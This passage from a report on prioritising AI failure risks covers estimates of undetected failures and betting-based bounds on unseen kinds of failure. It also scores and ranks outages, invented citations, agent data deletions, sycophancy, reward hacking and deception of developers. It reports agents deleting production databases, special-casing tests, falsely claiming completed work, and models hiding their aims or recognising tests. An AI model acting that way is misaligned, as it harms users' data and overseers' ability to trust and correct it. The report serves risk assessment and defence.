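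The 38.3 per cent isn't an estimate of U, because it leaves out every incident that neither people nor monitors noticed and may include some that a monitor would have caught a few minutes after a customer did. If monitors reported 617 of 1,000 known incidents and nobody noticed another 500, the monitors' share of all incidents would be 41 per cent instead of 62. Microsoft could estimate the number of unnoticed incidents by capture-recapture if its records showed which incidents a person and a monitor had each detected independently. The services have changed a lot since early 2024, so the exact 38.3 per cent figure is probably out of date.

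Other industries fill some of this gap with data on near misses, which are more common than accidents. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. They add that companies may have no way to detect some diffuse harms unless the people affected report them.

### How likely the next failure is to be a new kind

All these methods estimate how many failures people missed, but a developer about to release a model may care more about kinds of failure that haven't occurred in testing at all. The classic Good-Turing estimate addresses this using the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. If testers are still seeing many kinds for the first time, there are probably more to find. For example, if 1,000 test sessions include 50 kinds of failure that each appeared only once, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 50 in 1,000, or 5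 per cent.

The estimate is less reliable if the developer checks it after every session and stops as soon as it looks good, because the developer is then more likely to stop on a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an upper bound that holds no matter when the developer stops.

The idea comes from betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10 per cent. Each session without a new kind multiplies the money by 1.1, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the chance were exactly 10 per cent, the gambler would break even on average:

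(0.9 × 1.1) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 1

In such a game the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20. If the gambler does reach it, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a session revealing a new kind of failure is below 10 per cent. Reaching $20 takes 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, and each new kind sets the gambler back by about 25 sessions. Li and colleagues average over many gamblers who stake different amounts and start at different times, because one who starts at the first session loses nearly everything while the common failures are appearing for the first time.

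They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The bound fell below 10 per cent after an average of 3,045 sessions, and people would have to label all of them. In a version that lets an AI model do most of the labelling, people had to label only 896 sessions, but that version needed 8,943 sessions in all.

A 10 per cent bound is weak assurance for a popular product. If the product has a million sessions a day, up to 100,000 of them could contain a kind of failure the testers had never seen. The bound also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. As Li and colleagues point out, no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in testing could do unlimited damage.

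Labelling is the main weakness for insidious failures. The guarantee fails if the labeller systematically misses some failures, so the version with AI labels requires that a person has some chance of checking every true failure. In the experiment, any session that an earlier AI judge had scored at 70 or above for success counted as having no failure. An agent that special-cased its tests might well have reached that score. The bound would then cover new kinds of visible failure but not hidden ones. The bound also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in testing as in use, which may not be true of a model that recognises tests.

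### Which parts a team can measure

The objection that the scores are guesses is therefore right about some parts of insidiousness and wrong about others.

| Part of the score | What a team can measure | What it still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures missed | The detection rate for planted faults | Whether real faults are as easy to find |
| Number missed in a review | The overlap between separate reviewers | How much the faults differ in difficulty |
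| Time to notice | The dates when past failures began and came to light | How long the failures still running will last |
| New kinds of failure | How often testing still turns one up | How much harm a new kind would do |
| Harm that remains after repair | The result of a practice recovery | The value of lasting harm to people |

Average time to notice comes out too low if it leaves out the faults nobody has found yet. Suppose ten faults began on the same day, and a year later people have found five of them, taking two months on average. The average in the log is two months, although the other five faults have already run for twelve. The team should count those five as "at least twelve months", which raises the average to at least seven.

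How hard a failure is to reverse is also partly measurable. A company can delete a copy of its database and time the recovery. Jason Lemkin could have learned in advance from such a drill that Replit's rollback worked. A drill can't measure how many people would still believe a chatbot's false story after a correction, but a follow-up survey might give a rough estimate.

Judgement has some value where measurement isn't possible. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found. The median error was zero, so their guesses were too high about as often as too low. Individual estimates could still be far off, and an outsider can't tell which ones are. A team that scores a hidden failure should therefore record a range, such as "40 to 80 per cent missed", and note whether it comes from planted faults, overlapping reviews or somebody's experience.

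## How the order of concerns changes

Suppose a company runs a popular chatbot and a coding agent. Its risk team scores six failures from 1 to 5 on severity, likelihood, how hard they are to notice, and how hard they are to reverse. Severity is the harm from one occurrence, meaning one outage, one invented citation, one deletion, one sycophantic conversation, one reward hack, or one model that conceals its aims from its developer. Likelihood runs from 1 for something nobody has confirmed to 5 for something that happens routinely. For noticing and reversing, 5 is the hardest, and the team assumes ordinary checks such as error monitors, user ratings and standard tests.

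| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Noticing | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Invented citation | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent deletes data | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Reward hacking | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Deception of the developer | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The scores are illustrative, and raters would argue about most of them. The outage is the exception, because everyone sees it and there is little left to repair once service is back.

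### Scores for citations and deletions

Court records give some idea of how common invented citations are. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) cites a database kept by the law lecturer Damien Charlotin, which then had an estimated 712 decisions about hallucinated content, about 90 per cent of them from 2025. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, according to the AI vendor Vaquill (2026). The database covers only inventions that somebody caught, so it supports a high likelihood but can't show how many got through. Anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, but noticing gets a 3 because often nobody looks.

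*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including deletions, overwritten files and leaked passwords. Where the time of discovery was known, 83 per cent of users noticed the harm immediately. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of cases involved some permanent loss, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to repair. People rarely report a loss they haven't seen or one they fixed quickly, so the sample probably makes such failures look more visible and more permanent than they are.

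The reversing score depends heavily on backups. At PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, an agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds, and the disruption lasted over 30 hours, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Tom's Hardware reports that the hosting company, Railway, restored the data, apparently in full, and then widened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. In another case, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that a Swedish television production's backup system had failed, and the editors had to recut a whole season from raw footage. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor", not AI. A score of 4 suits a company that has never tested its backups, while a company with delayed deletion could justify a 2.

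A rater might also raise the likelihood of deletion to 3. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) confirmed 547 safety failures in public bug reports about AI coding tools, 134 of which involved destructive operations. But nobody knows how many sessions ended without a problem, and people are much more likely to report a deletion than an error that is hard to notice.

The team shouldn't borrow the severity scale from the same study. Al Hasan and Biswas reserve a 5 for immediate, irreversible harm and give silent degradation a 3. Adding a reversing score to that scale would count irreversibility twice, while a hidden failure would start two points lower. One of their examples of a 5, $2,400 of wasted cloud spending, wasn't immediate. It grew that large because nobody noticed it for six months.

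### Scores for sycophancy, reward hacking and deception

Sycophancy gets a 2 for severity because one flattering answer usually does little harm, and a 5 for likelihood because models take the user's side much more often than people do. The 4 for noticing applies if the company relies on users' ratings. A company that runs paired tests on its own app could justify a 2. Reversing gets a 3 because engineers can restore an older model in a day but can't undo the changes in users' beliefs. Conversations that confirm a delusion would need their own row, with a severity of 5 and a likelihood of perhaps 2.

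Reward hacking gets a 3 for severity, a compromise between harmless tricks and the special-cased dose function. Al Hasan and Biswas also give a 3 to an agent that disabled security code to get past failing tests. The 4 for likelihood reflects high rates in several recent tests, though the best models now score below 1 per cent on some. A company that looks only at test scores should choose 5 for noticing, while one that reads the code and keeps some tests hidden might choose 2. The 2 for reversing applies to a single hack found early. A habit of hacking learned in training would more reasonably get a 4.

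Deception gets a 5 for severity because a model that hid its aims could influence its own release and the training of later models. It gets a 5 for noticing because models often recognise tests, and a 5 for reversing because training against deception may only hide it. The 1 for likelihood is the least secure score in the table. It is based on a lack of confirmed cases and on METR's judgement of the mid-2026 models, so a more capable model could make it out of date.

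Raters could also disagree because they mean different things by deception. Al Hasan and Biswas use the word for 86 incidents in which an agent made an unsupported claim, such as having reverted a file. They count forged evidence separately and make no claim about intent. A team that scored these open cases might give them 2, 4, 2 and 2, treating them as a common nuisance rather than a possible catastrophe.

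### Three rules and three orders

The team could rank the failures in at least three ways. It could multiply severity by likelihood, as in a risk matrix. It could also multiply that product by the higher of the noticing and reversing scores. Or it could list the failures that score at least 4 on both noticing and reversing first, then order the rest by severity times likelihood. Products of ordinal scores have no sound meaning, and this report uses them only to show how the failures would be ranked in common practice.

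| Failure | Severity × likelihood | Multiplied by the higher of noticing and reversing | Place under the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 12 (1st) | 48 (1st) | 2nd |
| Sycophancy | 10 (joint 2nd) | 40 (2nd) | Joint 3rd |
| Service outage | 10 (joint 2nd) | 10 (6th) | Joint 3rd |
| Invented citation | 8 (joint 4th) | 24 (5th) | Joint 5th |
| Agent deletes data | 8 (joint 4th) | 32 (3rd) | Joint 5th |
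| Deception of the developer | 5 (6th) | 25 (4th) | 1st |

Multiplying by the insidiousness scores drops the outage from joint second to last. It moves deception up only two places, although deception has the highest possible score for both parts of insidiousness. The threshold rule uses the same scores but moves deception from last to first, so the choice of rule matters as much as the decision to score insidiousness.

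Multiplication favours reward hacking because its three scores are close together. The scores are 3, 4 and 4 for reward hacking, 2, 5 and 4 for sycophancy, and 5, 1 and 5 for deception. Each set adds up to 11, but the products are 48, 40 and 25. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiotherapy checks, warns that multiplying can give too much weight to middling ratings, particularly when severity is high and occurrence is low.

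Touzet and colleagues give a worked example of FMECA, a version of FMEA that ranks failures by criticality, in which a model has learned to trick its human reviewers. They call the severity catastrophic, the occurrence "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection extremely low, and conclude that the "extreme criticality score" justifies significant investment. Multiplication would not support that conclusion, because on the team's scales those descriptions would give about 5 × 1 × 5, or 25 out of a possible 125. The investment may well be justified, but the argument for it has to rely on something like the threshold rule.

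Such a rule makes sense because a company can cope with a failure if it can either notice it early enough or undo the harm. When it can do neither, it has to prevent the failure. Thresholds that override the product of the scores are also common in practice. In *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, a hospital study of experimental drugs, the team acted on every failure with the top severity score, whatever its product.

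But the rule ignores severity. The chatbot that covertly argued about economic policy might score 5 for noticing and 4 for reversing, which would put it at the top despite its tiny effect. Also requiring a severity of at least 4 would fix this.

### Changing one score at a time

When the scores are multiplied, raising deception's likelihood from 1 to 2 raises its product from 25 to 50 and moves it from fourth place to first. "Low but non-zero" could describe either likelihood score, and nobody can yet tell from evidence which is correct.

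The team can change one score in the table by one point in 39 ways without leaving the scale. Six of these changes put a different failure first under the multiplying rule. Sycophancy comes first in five, for instance if its severity rises to 3 or reward hacking's falls to 2, and deception comes first in the sixth. A seventh change, raising the likelihood of deletion to 3, produces a tie at 48.

Under the threshold rule, only one of the 39 changes alters first place. If sycophancy's reversing score rises to 4, sycophancy passes the threshold and moves ahead of deception, because its product of severity and likelihood is higher. With the severity requirement added, none of the 39 changes alters first place. This stability is partly a weakness, since the rule puts deception first no matter how unlikely it is.

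Real teams can disagree by much more than one point. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, from a British radiotherapy centre, scores for 17 of 34 failures varied by more than five points on at least one ten-point scale before the raters met. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, had nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres score 63 failures. Even after discussion, the physicists disagreed more about detectability than about severity or occurrence. The AI company's raters would probably also disagree most about noticing.

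Rangel and colleagues also compared two rules for selecting failures, using the same scores. The first selected failures that were in the top quarter by RPN or had a severity of at least 8. The second selected those rated Medium or High in the car industry's action priority table.

| How they combined the nine physicists' scores | Selected by RPN or severity | Selected by action priority |
|---|---|---|
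| Average of each score | 24 | 8 |
| Highest of each score | 30 | 38 |
| Lowest occurrence, highest severity, average detectability | 30 | 7 |

Action priority looks much stricter than the other rule in two rows and looser in the third. The physicists preferred it, partly because it was easier to apply, but a clinic that adopted it would still have to decide whose scores to use.

Rankings in other fields vary in how much they change under such tests. *CAPE* (2026) describes a system for ranking software vulnerabilities. Changing any one weight by half usually left the order almost intact, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. But halving the weight on either of two factors, one of them exploitability, pushed the correlation below 0.90 in more than a third of cases. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026)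 reports that, in an AI competition with 11 teams, modest changes to the scoring formula put different teams first, and the average correlation with the official ranking was only 0.61. The risk team could publish the same kind of check beside its ranking in a few lines.

### Separate lists for detection, prevention and recovery

A company may be better off with a separate list of failures for each kind of remedy, since it spends its money on remedies. There is some precedent for this. *Prometheus unbound*, an older work, includes irreversibility, persistence and delay among eight criteria for evaluating risks. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, match classes of risk to different management strategies. *A new and better way of classifying and managing risks?* summarises these classes, which have Greek names. Cassandra covers severe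 harm that appears long after its cause. Cyclops, which fits deception well, covers possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate reliably.

The team can draft each list from the scores it already has. It multiplies severity and likelihood by the noticing score for the detection list, and by the reversing score for the recovery list. For the prevention list, it uses the threshold order, since prevention matters most when detection and recovery don't work.

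| Detection | Prevention | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (48) | Deception | Agent deletes data (32) |
| Sycophancy (40) | Reward hacking | Sycophancy (30) |
| Deception (25) | Sycophancy and outage, tied | Deception (25) |
| Invented citation (24) | Citation and deletion, tied | Reward hacking (24) |
| Service outage (10) | | Invented citation (16) |
| Agent deletes data (8) | | Service outage (10) |

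Each list has a different failure at the top. Deletion comes last for detection, because users already see it, and first for recovery.

Hidden tests for reward hacking and paired tests for sycophancy are good candidates for detection funding because both are fairly cheap and already work. An automatic search for each cited case would be a similar check for invented citations.

To aid recovery, Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents found and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the file system as without it. This is a small test by the system's own designers, but the principle is sound, and Railway's delayed deletion works in a similar way.

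The company shouldn't simply leave the repair to the agent. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied what agents did after their code failed partway through. They estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries did harm that remained at the end of the run. Two-thirds of these harmful recoveries repeated something that had already happened, and others deleted data or ordered the wrong product.

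Deception's third place for recovery is misleading, because a high reversing score means that the harm is hard to undo, not that money would make it easier. Most of the useful spending on deception comes before release. Touzet and colleagues make the same distinction in a diagram of how people might lose control of an AI agent, which puts testing and interpretability tools among the preventive barriers and shutdown plans among the later ones. A test that catches a deceptive model before release is therefore both detection and prevention, and the company should put it on only one list to avoid funding or crediting it twice.

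### What the money buys

The lists still leave out cost. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) simulated organisations choosing which risks to reduce. Those that used simple formulas such as probability times impact sometimes achieved as little as 60 per cent of the risk reduction possible with the same budget. Ranking by risk reduction per dollar achieved 98 to 100 per cent, except with very small budgets. The simulations assumed that remedies didn't affect each other and that the organisation knew what each would achieve.

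Suppose the company has $1 million and these invented estimates:

| Remedy, in thousands of dollars | Yearly loss from the failure | Cost of the remedy | Loss it prevents | Prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests for reward hacking | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1.8 |
| Paired tests for sycophancy | 5,000 | 100 | 800 | 8 |
| Undo system for deletions | 4,000 | 400 | 2,400 | 6 |
| Automatic citation search | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |

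Funding remedies in order of the losses they address spends the whole budget on hidden tests for reward hacking and prevents $1.8 million in losses. Funding them in order of return pays for the other three remedies, prevents $4.2 million and leaves $300,000 unspent. Reward hacking is still the biggest problem in the table, but on these figures its remedy has the lowest return per dollar.

Deception isn't in the table because nobody has a defensible estimate of the loss it would cause or of how much a remedy would prevent. Entering zero would be wrong, and a guess large enough to matter would decide the result. The company could set aside a fixed share of the budget for deception and divide the rest according to returns. Choosing the size of that share still takes judgement, but separate lists make the judgement visible. In a single list, it is hidden in the choice between a 1 and a 2 for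 likelihood.

The single list from the multiplying rule would also lead to a lopsided budget. A company that could afford to address only the top two failures would choose reward hacking and sycophancy, and would probably buy better tests for both. It would spend nothing on undoing deletions or preventing deception. Taking the first entry from each of the three lists would cover all three kinds of remedy, though the company should still drop any remedy that costs too much for what it achieves.

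*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranked areas of AI safety research to guide funding. It asked 53 experts to rate areas by importance and by how much progress $10 million could buy over two years, then multiplied the two averages. Of the 76 areas with enough ratings, evaluating deception and related behaviour came third and monitoring AI agents came fourth. Nine of the top 15 concerned evaluation, detection or monitoring, though an area that combined continuous monitoring with incident response came 33rd.

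Only four experts rated the deception area, and the survey closed in March 2025, so the area's exact rank means little. Multiplying two agreement scales is also no sounder than calculating an RPN. But O'Brien and colleagues asked about the value of the next $10 million rather than the size of the risk, which is the right question for a funder. Detection may have scored well partly because evaluations produce measurable results within two years, while some prevention work takes longer.

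Remedies can also fail together. Cox argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (2009) that working down a priority list gives poor results when the benefits of different remedies are uncertain but correlated, and recommends choosing the remedies together as a portfolio. For example, two monitors for reward hacking that rely on the same AI model could fail for the same reasons, and the second would then add nothing.
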